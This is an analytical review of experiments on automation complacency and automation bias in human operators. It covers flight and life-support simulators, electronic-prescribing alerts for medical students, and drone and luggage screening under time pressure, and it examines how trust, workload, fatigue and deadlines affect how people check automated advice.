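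The 1992 simulation can illustrate how much a sensible person might miss. A fault that the automation overlooks stays on the gauge for ten seconds. A participant who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds has a one-in-three chance of seeing it, and so misses two-thirds of such faults. Seeing all of them takes a glance every ten seconds, or 60 in a ten-minute block, so each glance catches on average one-sixtieth of the faults in the block. Let *n* be the number of faults that the automation misses per block, *V* the value of catching one and *k* the cost of looking away from the other tasks. A glance is worthwhile when

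*V* × *n* ÷ 60 > *k*

The checking inequality also applies here, with glances in place of checks. If the automation misses two faults per block, watching it is worthwhile only if catching a fault is worth more than 30 glances. If it misses seven, the threshold falls to about 8.6. Someone who values a caught fault at 20 glances should therefore watch the worse automation constantly and never look at the better one, and will miss every failure of the better one despite knowing exactly how reliable it is. Participants in the 1992 experiment could not calculate any of this, because their instructions did not say how much a missed fault mattered compared with poor steering.

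In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built a more complete model of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task. In it, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The simple inequality gives the same result for anyone who values a caught fault at more than 30 glances or at fewer than 8.6. Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account would suggest, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made it worse as they grew used to the automation, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that complacency was the cause.

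Moray and Inagaki's objection explains why someone might ignore automation that misses two faults in 16. It is a weaker explanation for people whose automation always missed seven. They had more faults to find than people with variable automation, who had 4.5 on average, so they had at least as much reason to look, whatever value they placed on catching a fault. Yet they found far fewer. This suggests they did monitor too little, although the evidence is indirect because the experimenters recorded key presses, and a person can glance at a gauge without noticing that the pointer has moved.

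### Measuring checks against a standard

The best schedule for watching gauges depends on values that nobody has stated. Setting a standard is easier when the machine offers a diagnosis, because an expert can list the readings that would confirm it or rule it out. Bahner and colleagues took this approach in Berlin in 2008. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system, and whenever the system failed, an automated aid told them what had gone wrong. The researchers then compared the list with the readings each person consulted.

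*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. The participants who followed it had generally been accepting diagnoses without checking them properly, which was more common among people who had never seen the aid fail. Only a minority of those who consulted every necessary reading followed the wrong diagnosis.

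These results are the most direct answer to Moray and Inagaki, since they show people checking less than a full check requires. The answer is only partial, because someone who skips a reading that is very unlikely to change the diagnosis may be using their time well.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. They concluded that both occur in experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This last finding counts against the idea that people merely hold a false belief about the machine, which a warning ought to correct. Their account also makes it harder to treat trust and workload as rival explanations, because trust can influence where people direct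 their attention and workload limits how much of it they have. But it does not settle whether a particular person divided their attention badly.

### Checking everything and still missing the error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's first experiment included a group that worked without an aid, which most simulator studies of complacency lack. Fifty-six engineering students, in four groups of 14, supervised the air supply of a simulated space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm went off and a clock started. The student had to identify the fault and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. Three groups had an aid that diagnosed the fault. In one of these groups, the aid also recommended what to do, and in another it carried out the whole procedure once the student agreed.

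Students had to click on a reading to see it, so the computer logged every check. Two to four readings were enough to confirm most diagnoses. The researchers told the students who had an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. The unaided students had already diagnosed 18 more faults by hand than the others, and the extra practice may have helped them. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because every group diagnosed 81% to 87% of faults correctly at the start, when nobody had an aid.

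Lack of time doesn't explain the gap well either. Everyone had the same secondary tasks, and the students with an aid reported a lower workload than those without one. As soon as students started using the most automated aid, they also got better at recording carbon dioxide on time. If the aid freed some of their attention, they seem to have used at least part of it on the other tasks.

According to the logs, students with an aid consulted an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings on ordinary faults. The figure was 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required the student to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart. Students whose aid did everything for them were the most likely to skip that step. So students checked less when checking took more effort, as the inequality predicts, but the differences were small.

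Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened every reading they needed to check it. The other 11 had, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something looked odd. Those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign of "looking but not seeing".

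The students caught 57% of errors, which equals *v* × *d*, the chance of checking multiplied by the chance that a check exposes the error. If all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis made a full check, then 35 of the 42 students did so (*v* = 83%), and 24 of those 35 checks exposed the error (*d* = 69%). The other 11 students made a full check but missed the error, and a supervisor who looked only at the log would have counted them as careful.

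The researchers examined this more closely in a second experiment, with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings were related. The answers suggested that students made the same error for three different reasons. Some had not finished checking. Some had looked at everything but could not report what they had seen. Others could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway. Skitka had looked for this discounting of evidence with written scenarios and had not found it. Only this last group of students clearly chose the aid's diagnosis over evidence that they had understood. Experience with the aid also affected the students, and a failure affected them more than a run of correct diagnoses.

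### Operators who had been awake all night

The same Berlin laboratory reduced people's capacity by keeping them awake instead of adding tasks. In an experiment published in 2011, 32 engineering students ran the life-support simulation once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid was right throughout the first session. Near the end of the second, it gave one wrong diagnosis, which half of the students received by day and half at night.

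If people skip checks because they lack the capacity to make them, tired students should have checked less. They checked more.

| | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Necessary readings consulted, when the aid was right | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, when the aid was right | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The extra care made other work harder. By day, students clicked on the icon slightly faster with the aid than without it (1,907 against 2,006 milliseconds), but at night their responses grew slower as the session went on, even with the aid. They kept up the carbon dioxide records but reported more effort. Students with the more automated aid also had more difficulty at night when they had to go back to diagnosing faults by hand.

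The researchers suggested that tired operators check more carefully to guard against their own mistakes, or perhaps to keep themselves awake. They added that this might hold only when the overall workload is fairly low. A tired student in the simulator could respond late to an icon without much harm, whereas a tired physician with a full inbox may have no task that is safe to neglect. The difference in errors also rests on one wrong diagnosis per student. An exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is only suggestive for such a small experiment. The two groups also had different histories, because students who met the wrong diagnosis by day had spent their first session with the aid at night.

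Even so, the experiment gives reason not to treat every kind of strain as the same cause. Fatigue reduces a person's attention but does not add a task. It may also make people doubt their own judgement and so take more care. Findings about tired reviewers therefore may not apply to reviewers who are short of time.

### What an added task changes

An added task increases *k* in the inequality for glances, which is the loss from taking attention away from other work. Without steering and fuel management, participants lose almost nothing by looking at the gauges, so looking is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the automation might fail at all. People who overestimate the automation should then find nearly every failure, as well-informed people would. Participants in the single-task experiment of 1993 did find nearly every failure, so their good monitoring does not show that they trusted the automation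 appropriately.

Poor monitoring under load is equally ambiguous. Suppose the automation misses two faults per block, and a person who knows this thinks catching a fault is worth 40 glances. That is above the threshold of 30, so they watch closely. A new task then doubles what they give up with each glance, so a caught fault is worth only 20 glances and they stop looking. They now miss every fault instead of none, though their beliefs haven't changed. Someone who wrongly thinks the automation misses only one fault per block has a threshold of 60 glances, so they don't look in either condition and their misses don't rise. In this example, the increase under load comes entirely from the person whose trust is accurate.

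To detect misplaced trust, an experimenter has to hold the other tasks constant and change the machine or what people believe about it. The comparison between constant and variable automation did this, so it is better evidence about trust than the more famous comparison between one task and three. Manzey and colleagues also kept the other tasks the same when they compared aided and unaided students, and their logs showed who had checked. But all their students had the same two secondary tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether the 11 who looked but missed the contradiction would have noticed it without those tasks.

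## Electronic prescribing: complexity, interruptions and mental load

In an Australian experiment on electronic prescribing, participants had one task and no deadline, yet they missed far more errors when the system's alerts were wrong than when it gave none. This result gives reason to doubt that complacency occurs only when people have competing tasks. Many researchers had drawn that conclusion because people in the flight simulations monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do. David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University published three analyses of the prescribing data, the first with several co-authors. The analyses cover the errors participants made (2017), their mental load (2018) and the information they looked up (2019).

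### Nine patients, with and without alerts

The participants were 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree, and each used a simulated prescribing system to treat nine fictional patients. For each patient, they read a short history and a list of medicines. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient, and students had to leave it out and prescribe the rest. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Students could check any medicine by opening its page in the system's drug reference.

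For three of the patients, the system gave no alerts. For another three, it gave a correct alert when the student prescribed the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one, so a student could make an omission error and a commission error with the same patient.

Each set of three patients included a simple scenario, a complex scenario and a simple scenario with an interruption. The simple scenarios had three medicines and three other relevant facts, such as an allergy or a test result. The complex scenario had eight medicines and nine other facts. The interruption came while the student was reading the drug reference, and the student had to find and remember three pieces of information and calculate a dose before going on.

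The table gives the error rates that Lyell and colleagues reported in 2017.

| Scenario | Missed the error, no alerts | Missed the error, correct alerts | Missed the error, incorrect alerts | Withheld a safe medicine, no alerts | Withheld a safe medicine after a false alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
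| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, students caught 50.9% of the errors. Incorrect alerts lowered that by 28.7 percentage points, which means they made students miss about 56% of the errors they would otherwise have caught (28.7 ÷ 50.9).

Lack of time is a poor explanation for the added misses. Students could take as long as they liked, and had the same drug reference whether or not the system gave alerts. But they had little to lose by skipping a check, since no real patient could come to harm and the reward for taking part was two movie vouchers and a certificate. The added misses are automation bias in the narrow sense, but students may have relied on the alerts because they trusted them or because checking didn't seem worth the trouble.

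### Why complexity made no difference

If a heavy mental load causes automation bias, incorrect alerts should have increased missed errors more in complex scenarios than in simple ones. They raised the share of missed errors by 26.7 percentage points in complex scenarios and 33.3 in simple ones, a difference (the interaction) of about −7 points. Treating the four percentages as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −23 to +10 points. The data are therefore compatible with a modest positive interaction, but hardly with one as large as the 15 points in the invented experiment earlier.

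This result is less convincing because complexity barely made the task harder without alerts. Students missed 45.8% of errors in simple scenarios and 48.3% in complex ones. Lyell and colleagues accept that this limited their ability to test complexity, and suggest that the two kinds of scenario were too similar in difficulty. They also cite a 2014 experiment by Goddard and colleagues, in which general practitioners chose medicines for written cases. Harder cases reduced the doctors' unaided accuracy, but difficulty had no effect on how often they followed wrong advice.

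Students found the complex scenarios more demanding, according to the 2018 analysis, and took longer on them, with a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple ones. They had no deadline, so they could handle the extra work by taking more time. The result counts against the idea that a demanding task is enough to produce automation bias, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when a demanding task has to be finished in a fixed time.

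### Why interruptions made no difference

Without alerts, students missed somewhat more errors when they were interrupted, but the difference was not statistically significant. With incorrect alerts, interruptions made almost no difference to the number of errors missed. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the screen helped students resume their work, because half-finished prescriptions were still visible. The students also had ample time to remember what they had been doing. A physician who answers a call and then rushes through the next prescription has neither advantage.

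The timing of the interruption also limits the test. It came only when a student was already reading the drug reference, so it couldn't affect the decision to open the reference. The researchers also excluded scenarios in which the interruption never happened, which removed 36 of 120 scenarios without alerts but only four of 120 with incorrect alerts. If students looked nothing up in most of those 36, the test compares fairly careful students without alerts to nearly all students with incorrect ones.

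### Alerts changed which medicines students checked

The prescribing system logged which pages of the drug reference each student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these logs to compare students' checking with and without alerts. They left out the interrupted scenarios, so each column of the table covers 240 scenarios.

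| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the page on the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the error after opening the page | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the error without opening the page | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

With incorrect alerts, students opened the page on the dangerous medicine about a third as often as they did without alerts. However, they opened the page on the safe medicine that was wrongly flagged 48.9% of the time. Students looked up flagged medicines in nearly half of cases, whether the alert was right or wrong, but rarely looked up a dangerous medicine that had no alert.

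A student who had time to look up one medicine had time to look up another, so this pattern suggests that students took the absence of an alert to mean that a medicine was safe. The pattern may have other causes, though. Each alert gave direct access to the page on its medicine, which made that page slightly easier to check. When there were no alerts, the researchers told students so and advised them to use the reference, which may have prompted some of the checking.

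Students may also have learned to stop checking once they had found one error, because every list contained exactly one. A student who accepted a false alert (a commission error) might have assumed that it was the error on that list, stopped looking and so missed the real one (an omission error). Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two kinds of error, because students could make both in the same scenarios.

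The share of time that students spent on the reference also fell, from 34% in scenarios without alerts to 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. These averages exclude scenarios in which the student never opened the reference. Eleven students opened it in none of the six scenarios, and 34 opened it in all six. Still, differences between students accounted for only 23% of the variation in the share of time spent reading.

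Complexity reduced checking too, even though nobody was in a hurry. Students spent 33.6% of their time on the reference in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Applying those shares to the median times gives about 55 seconds of reading for the three medicines in a simple scenario and 63 seconds for the eight in a complex one, or roughly 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. These estimates are rough because the shares and the medians cover different sets of scenarios.

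Lyell and colleagues found it puzzling that students checked less in complex scenarios without making more automation bias errors. The students may have saved time mainly on medicines they already knew to be safe. Reading time per medicine fell much more than the share of students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine. That share fell from 51.7% to 42.5% without alerts and from 17.5% to 13.3% with incorrect alerts, and neither drop was statistically significant.

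### Opening the right page and still missing the error

Some students opened the page that should have exposed the error and prescribed the medicine anyway. Manzey and colleagues found the same "looking but not seeing" in their process-control simulator. It happened in 17 (46%) of the 37 cases in which students with incorrect alerts opened the right page, and in 40 (35%) of the 113 cases without alerts.

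More than a third of these checks failed even without machine advice. The incorrect alerts may have made failure more likely, but a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment confirms that people often look at the evidence without seeing the error, but it does not establish that automation causes this.

The students who checked an unflagged medicine despite the alerts did slightly worse than the larger group who checked without alerts. They were probably a careful or suspicious minority who might otherwise have done better, so the comparison may understate how much the alerts impaired their reading.

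A student can check the reference and still miss an error for ordinary reasons. They may open a page to find the usual dose and never reach the warnings, or read a warning without connecting it to a condition in the patient's history. These cases look the same in the log, but Lyell and colleagues found that students who missed errors spent a smaller share of their time on the reference than those who caught them (24.7% compared with 28.4%). They conclude that verification is a matter of degree, and that recording whether someone opened a page captures only part of it.

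Most of the added misses came from students who did not open the page. If students with incorrect alerts had opened the right page as often as they did without alerts, and their miss rates with and without opening it had stayed the same, they would have missed 65% of errors instead of 77%. If students without alerts had opened it only as often as they did with incorrect alerts, and their miss rates had likewise stayed the same, they would have missed 54% instead of 47%. By these calculations, opening the right page less often accounts for between 7 and 12 of the 30 percentage points that incorrect alerts added.

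The rest comes mainly from the rise in misses among students who did not open the page, from 57.5% without alerts to 82.8% with incorrect alerts. Without alerts, these students presumably caught errors from what they already knew or from reading about another medicine on the list. The alerts seem to have made students think less carefully about unflagged medicines, as well as look them up less often. But students chose whether to open a page, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the division of the 30 points is only approximate.

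A log of opened pages does not record the checks physicians make against their own knowledge, so a hospital that measured checking with such a log would not notice if those checks stopped.

Students also had trouble rejecting false alerts. Among those who opened the page on the safe medicine, 45.9% still withheld it, compared with 82.8% of those who did not. (These percentages match those for missed errors with incorrect alerts by coincidence.) The researchers had told students to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert, but to do so a student had to confirm that a page did not mention a problem, which is harder than spotting a warning. Some may also have withheld the medicine because they were unsure, without really believing the alert.

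### What students knew about the alerts

The researchers told students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always double-check them. The system gave alerts for six patients, and they were wrong for three. A student who took "occasionally" to mean one patient in twenty would have expected a tenth of the actual failure rate.

This matters for diagnosing over-trust, because students' estimates of how often the alerts failed came partly from the experimenters. A student who relied on the alerts too much may simply have believed the instructions. Students had little chance to discover that the system was unreliable unless they checked.

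The students did not trust the alerts blindly, since they overrode correct ones in 8.3% of scenarios, often on the grounds that the medicine treated the patient's condition or that the patient already took it. Lyell and colleagues conclude that some students had trouble recognising both when the system was right and when it was wrong. Asking students to estimate the system's accuracy after each patient could have shown whether those who missed errors also overestimated it.

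The high failure rate also means the results do not indicate how many patients such a system would harm. In a hospital, where most alerts might be correct, their benefit could easily outweigh the added misses. Yet students might have relied even more on a system that failed less often, because they would have had fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

Only 5.8% of the students had any previous training in electronic prescribing, and 55.8% rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. Experienced physicians would probably recognise more of the dangerous medicines without help, but they work with many more alerts than these students saw. It is therefore hard to say whether incorrect alerts would cause more or fewer extra misses among physicians than among the students.

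### Lower mental load among students who missed errors

In the 2018 analysis, published in Human Factors, students who made omission errors reported significantly lower cognitive load (the demand a task places on working memory) than students who caught the errors. If overload had caused the omissions, they should have reported higher load. Lyell and colleagues interpret the lower load as a sign that these students put less mental effort into the task.

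That interpretation is plausible, but the correlation does not show what caused the errors. Checking a medicine takes work, so a student who opens the reference, reads the warnings and compares them with the patient's history will report a higher load than one who accepts the system's output. Low load may therefore result from not checking.

This correlation could appear even if overload caused students to skip checks. Suppose that, before any checking, half of the students would rate a scenario's demands at 3 on a nine-point scale and the other half at 5. Higher demands discourage checking, so 80% of the students at 3 check the dangerous medicine, but only 40% of those at 5. If checking adds 2 points to a student's rating, those who check report an average load of 5.7, and those who don't report 4.5. A researcher who saw only these averages would conclude that overload did not reduce checking,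 although in this example it is the only reason the two halves check at different rates.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that load questionnaires also interrupt people's work and ask them to look back on it. A rating given after a decision combines the demands the person faced with the effort they chose to make. AHRQ says that surprisingly little research has used such ratings to study whether diagnostic errors increase with perceived load.

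Even when load is measured from computer records, a physician who checks thoroughly can look much like one who is struggling to cope. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care*, a 2026 paper on prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs, starts from the hypothesis that physicians who follow the guidelines will show more cognitive effort. Its measures include repeated actions to gather information, time spent on each activity and the length of the visit.

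One result from the prescribing experiment doesn't fully fit this explanation. Students who acted on false alerts reported about the same load as those who rejected them, which Lyell and colleagues call curious. Yet students had opened the relevant page in 75% of the cases in which they rightly prescribed the safe medicine, compared with only 35% of those in which they wrongly withheld it. If opening a page added much to a student's load, those who rejected the alerts should have reported a higher load. Perhaps dealing with an alert takes some effort whether or not a student looks it up, but Lyell and colleagues report no test of this.

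The comparison between simple and complex scenarios is better evidence about load because the experimenters decided which scenarios were complex, and students' diligence could not affect how many medicines were on the list. Complexity raised students' load without increasing the effect of incorrect alerts, and reverse causation cannot explain that result. The comparison's main weaknesses are that complexity hardly affected errors when students worked unaided and that students could take more time when they needed it.

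### Harder checks and a heavier load

In the same year as the first analysis, two of the researchers published a review that seems to point the other way. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) selected 40 studies from 890 papers and rated how hard it was to verify the machine's output in each task. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the output was hard to verify. They concluded that automation bias appears to be associated with cognitive load, and suggested reducing that load.

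Later papers differ in how much weight they give this conclusion. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite the review for the stronger view that cognitive overload is the most significant obstacle to adequate verification. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes the literature as inconclusive on whether cognitive load and similar factors consistently contribute to automation bias. This caution seems justified, because Lyell and Coiera compared different studies, few of which reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition, and because diagnostic tasks differ from monitoring tasks in many ways besides the difficulty of checking.

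Distinguishing the difficulty of a check from the number of checks makes the review and the experiment easier to reconcile. The review rated how hard it is to verify the machine's output in a given task. In the prescribing experiment, a complex scenario mainly required more checks. For each one, students still had to open one page and compare it with the patient's history, although a longer history gave them more to compare.

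A 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo supports this distinction. In the easier version of their monitoring task, people watched gauges with the danger zones marked. In the harder version, they saw only numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. This made each check harder, and people monitored less well. Lyell and colleagues contrast this result with their own finding that complexity made no difference.

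Difficult checks can lead to errors in two ways. A person may try to check and run out of mental capacity, or may see that a check will be laborious and not attempt it. Romeo and Conti link the second to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people tend to minimise mental effort. Someone who avoids a laborious check will miss the error and report a low load. Avoidance could therefore explain both why automation bias increased with the difficulty of verification in the review and why people who missed errors in the 2018 analysis reported less load than those who caught them.

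Students with no deadline still didn't open the page on the dangerous medicine in 203 of 240 scenarios with incorrect alerts. The cognitive-miser account also fits this behaviour, but it doesn't rule out over-trust as a further reason.

Lyell and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. Automation bias may appear once a task passes some threshold of complexity, and even the simple scenarios may have been above it. This is possible because students missed many errors when working unaided, but no scenario was easy enough to test it. A follow-up could keep the list of medicines the same and place the crucial warning either beside the medicine's name or deep in a long page. If putting the warning beside the name removed most of the effect of incorrect alerts, that would suggest that the effort of checking had deterred students. If they still overlooked the warning there, neither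 the number of medicines nor the effort of looking them up would be a good explanation.

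## Drone target detection and baggage screening: short deadlines

The medical students in the prescribing experiment had no time limit, but people in experiments on drone surveillance and baggage screening often have ten seconds or less to decide whether an image contains a target. An automated aid also gives an answer, and the experimenter can shorten the deadline without changing how often the aid is right. In some of these experiments, hurried people followed the aid more, which made their decisions more accurate even though it looks like automation bias.

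### Reliable and unreliable aids

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time were more likely to depend on the aid. The added dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when the aid was unreliable.

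The loss with the unreliable aid is hard to interpret, because a deadline also harms people who work alone. Performance might have fallen even if nobody had depended on the aid more. The gain with the reliable aid is clearer evidence of greater dependence. Having less time to look can't by itself make anyone better at finding targets, so the improvement probably came from following the aid more often.

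*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a related 2009 paper by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to follow it, and did as well as the aid or better. So the unhurried people relied on the aid too little, and the deadline corrected this. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be used to make people rely more on highly reliable systems.

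### When following the aid more is a gain

The same change in behaviour can help with one aid and hurt with another. For example, suppose a hurried screener judges 1,000 bags and would judge 80% of them correctly without the aid. The screener follows the aid on some bags, chosen at random, and judges the rest alone. The table assumes that the aid and the screener make their mistakes independently.

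| | Follows the aid on 40% of bags | Follows the aid on 80% of bags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid is right 95% of the time: total errors | 140 | 80 |
| Aid is right 95% of the time: aid's errors that get through | 26 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Aid is right 65% of the time: total errors | 260 | 320 |
| Aid is right 65% of the time: aid's errors that get through | 182 of 350 | 294 of 350 |

The overreliance rate rises from 52% to 84% with either aid, but the screener makes 60 fewer errors in total with the better aid and 60 more with the worse one. An experimenter who looked only at the cases with wrong advice would miss this difference and see the same growing bias with both aids.

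Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *h* the screener's own accuracy and *w* the share of bags on which the screener follows the aid. The share of correct decisions is then

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

This increases with *w* whenever *a* is greater than *h*, and a deadline lowers *h*. If an aid is right 85% of the time, a screener who is right 90% of the time when unhurried should ignore it, but should follow it once haste has cut their accuracy to 80%, even though their opinion of the aid hasn't changed. Relying more on an aid under a deadline is therefore not in itself a bias.

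The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. When screeners follow the better aid more, they let through 16 more of its errors but make 76 fewer of their own. This reduces total harm unless one of the aid's errors is at least 4.75 times as harmful as one of the screener's.

Tunstall and Rice also varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. The formula suggests this is because people can find easy targets even in a hurry, so *h* stays high and they have less to gain from the aid.

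### Habit and haste

People may keep following an aid once they are no longer under time pressure. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, gave 72 students an aid that was right 95% of the time and tested them in two sessions, with or without time pressure in each. Students who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again. The researchers conclude that these students had learned that following the aid worked well, and kept following it when they had time to overrule it.

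With such an accurate aid, that was probably sensible. But if people develop the same habit with a worse aid, they may not start checking again even when they have more time. In an experiment that tests the same people with and without a deadline, the habit could also make the deadline's effect look smaller than it is.

It is less clear whether hurried people follow an aid because they have worked out that doing so helps. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that demanding conditions leave people with fewer mental resources for deciding when to rely on a machine, so they are likely to go by intuition. People who do so might follow a poor aid as readily as a good one.

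### Measuring how much of a bag people search

An experiment on baggage screening recorded how thoroughly people searched as well as what they decided. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second. It then turned grey, and they had to uncover it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse. Some had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. Everyone judged 120 bags alone and 120 with an aid that showed red if it found a weapon and green if it didn't.

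The computer recorded how much of the image each person uncovered. This measures checking more finely than the log of opened pages in the prescribing experiment, because it shows how far each person got with the search. But it has a similar weakness, because a person can uncover a knife without recognising it.

People uncovered an average of 47.2% of the display when the bag was safe and 27.2% when it held a weapon, because they could stop as soon as they found one. Both the deadline and the aid reduced this difference, which indicates how much further people searched when there was nothing to find.

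| Condition | Extra area uncovered on safe bags |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 22.7 percentage points |
| 5 seconds | 16.8 percentage points |
| Without the aid | 22.0 percentage points |
| With the aid | 18.0 percentage points |

The two effects did not interact significantly, so there is no evidence that the aid shortened the search more for hurried people than for unhurried ones. Lack of time is a poor explanation for the aid's effect on people who had 10 seconds, because the reported averages imply that they took about 6.5 seconds to clear a safe bag. That figure excludes bags on which they answered wrongly, very late or not at all.

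The shorter search isn't evidence of over-trust either. In each block of 60 bags, the aid gave 23 green signals, and only one was wrong. A green signal reduced the chance of a weapon from 50% to about 4%. By the checking inequality, searching further was worth much less after a green signal than without the aid, so someone who knew how accurate the aid was would also have stopped sooner.

When a bag held a weapon, the deadline did not significantly change how much people uncovered, but they searched faster and missed more weapons. This suggests that the deadline lowered *d*, the chance that a check exposes the error, in the formula *v* × *d* for the share of errors caught. The shorter search of safe bags suggests that the deadline also lowered *v*, because people were more willing to give up before they had looked everywhere.

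Hurried people also seem to have concentrated on the places where weapons were most likely to be. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with 5 seconds found weapons there 4.8 percentage points more often than weapons elsewhere, while people with 10 seconds found both equally often. Searching the most likely place first is a good use of limited time, but it makes people more likely to miss errors in unusual places.

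### Why haste did not increase reliance on the screening aid

Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried people depended more on the aid, in contrast to the drone experiments. The next table gives people's results averaged over bags screened with and without the aid. Sensitivity is the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones.

| | Correct decisions | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
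| People with 10 seconds | 90.4% | 2.81 |
| People with 5 seconds | 83.7% | 1.96 |
| Aid alone | 85% | 2.59 |

The researchers suggest that the earlier experiments used much tighter deadlines, and that their own task was fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable. The accuracy figures support this explanation. Following the aid every time would have raised hurried people's accuracy by only about 1.3 percentage points and lowered unhurried people's by 5.4. Overall, people were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

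Whether hurried people relied on the aid too little depends on which mistake they most wanted to avoid. The aid flagged 97% of weapons, whereas people with 5 seconds found about 84%. But the aid also flagged about 27% of safe bags. Someone who cared much more about missing a weapon than about opening a bag unnecessarily should have followed its red signals more often.

On a trust questionnaire given after they used the aid, hurried participants rated it lower on average than those who had 10 seconds. On a four-point scale, they rated its reliability 2.43, compared with 2.73, and its usefulness 2.68, compared with 3.15. The paper reports no statistical test of these differences, but if haste made people trust machines more, we would expect the hurried group's ratings to be higher.

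The researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon". Some of the weapons that hurried people missed may therefore have been in bags they never finished judging, which could help explain why the deadline increased missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by only 4.0. The aid also missed just two weapons per participant, both near the end of a block, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether haste leads to more omission errors. With 45 participants, it could easily have failed to detect a modest interaction.

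### Advice before and after the inspection

Two luggage-screening experiments published in 2022 varied the aid's reliability as well as the deadline. Participants worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one, and each had 4.5 seconds for some bags and 9 seconds for others.

In one experiment, people saw the aid's advice before they inspected each bag. The shorter deadline harmed performance whether or not they had an aid. In the other, people inspected each bag, then saw the advice and made a final decision. In that experiment, the shorter deadline harmed only the people without an aid. The shorter deadline did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

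Perhaps people who have already inspected a bag know how unsure they are and can use the advice when they need it. But the order of advice differed between two experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) also found that time pressure lowered the sensitivity of people who worked alone, but not of people with a highly reliable aid. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, again by uncovering it with a mouse. They searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid. The researchers interpret the reduced search with the aid as a sign that people followed it without checking it thoroughly.

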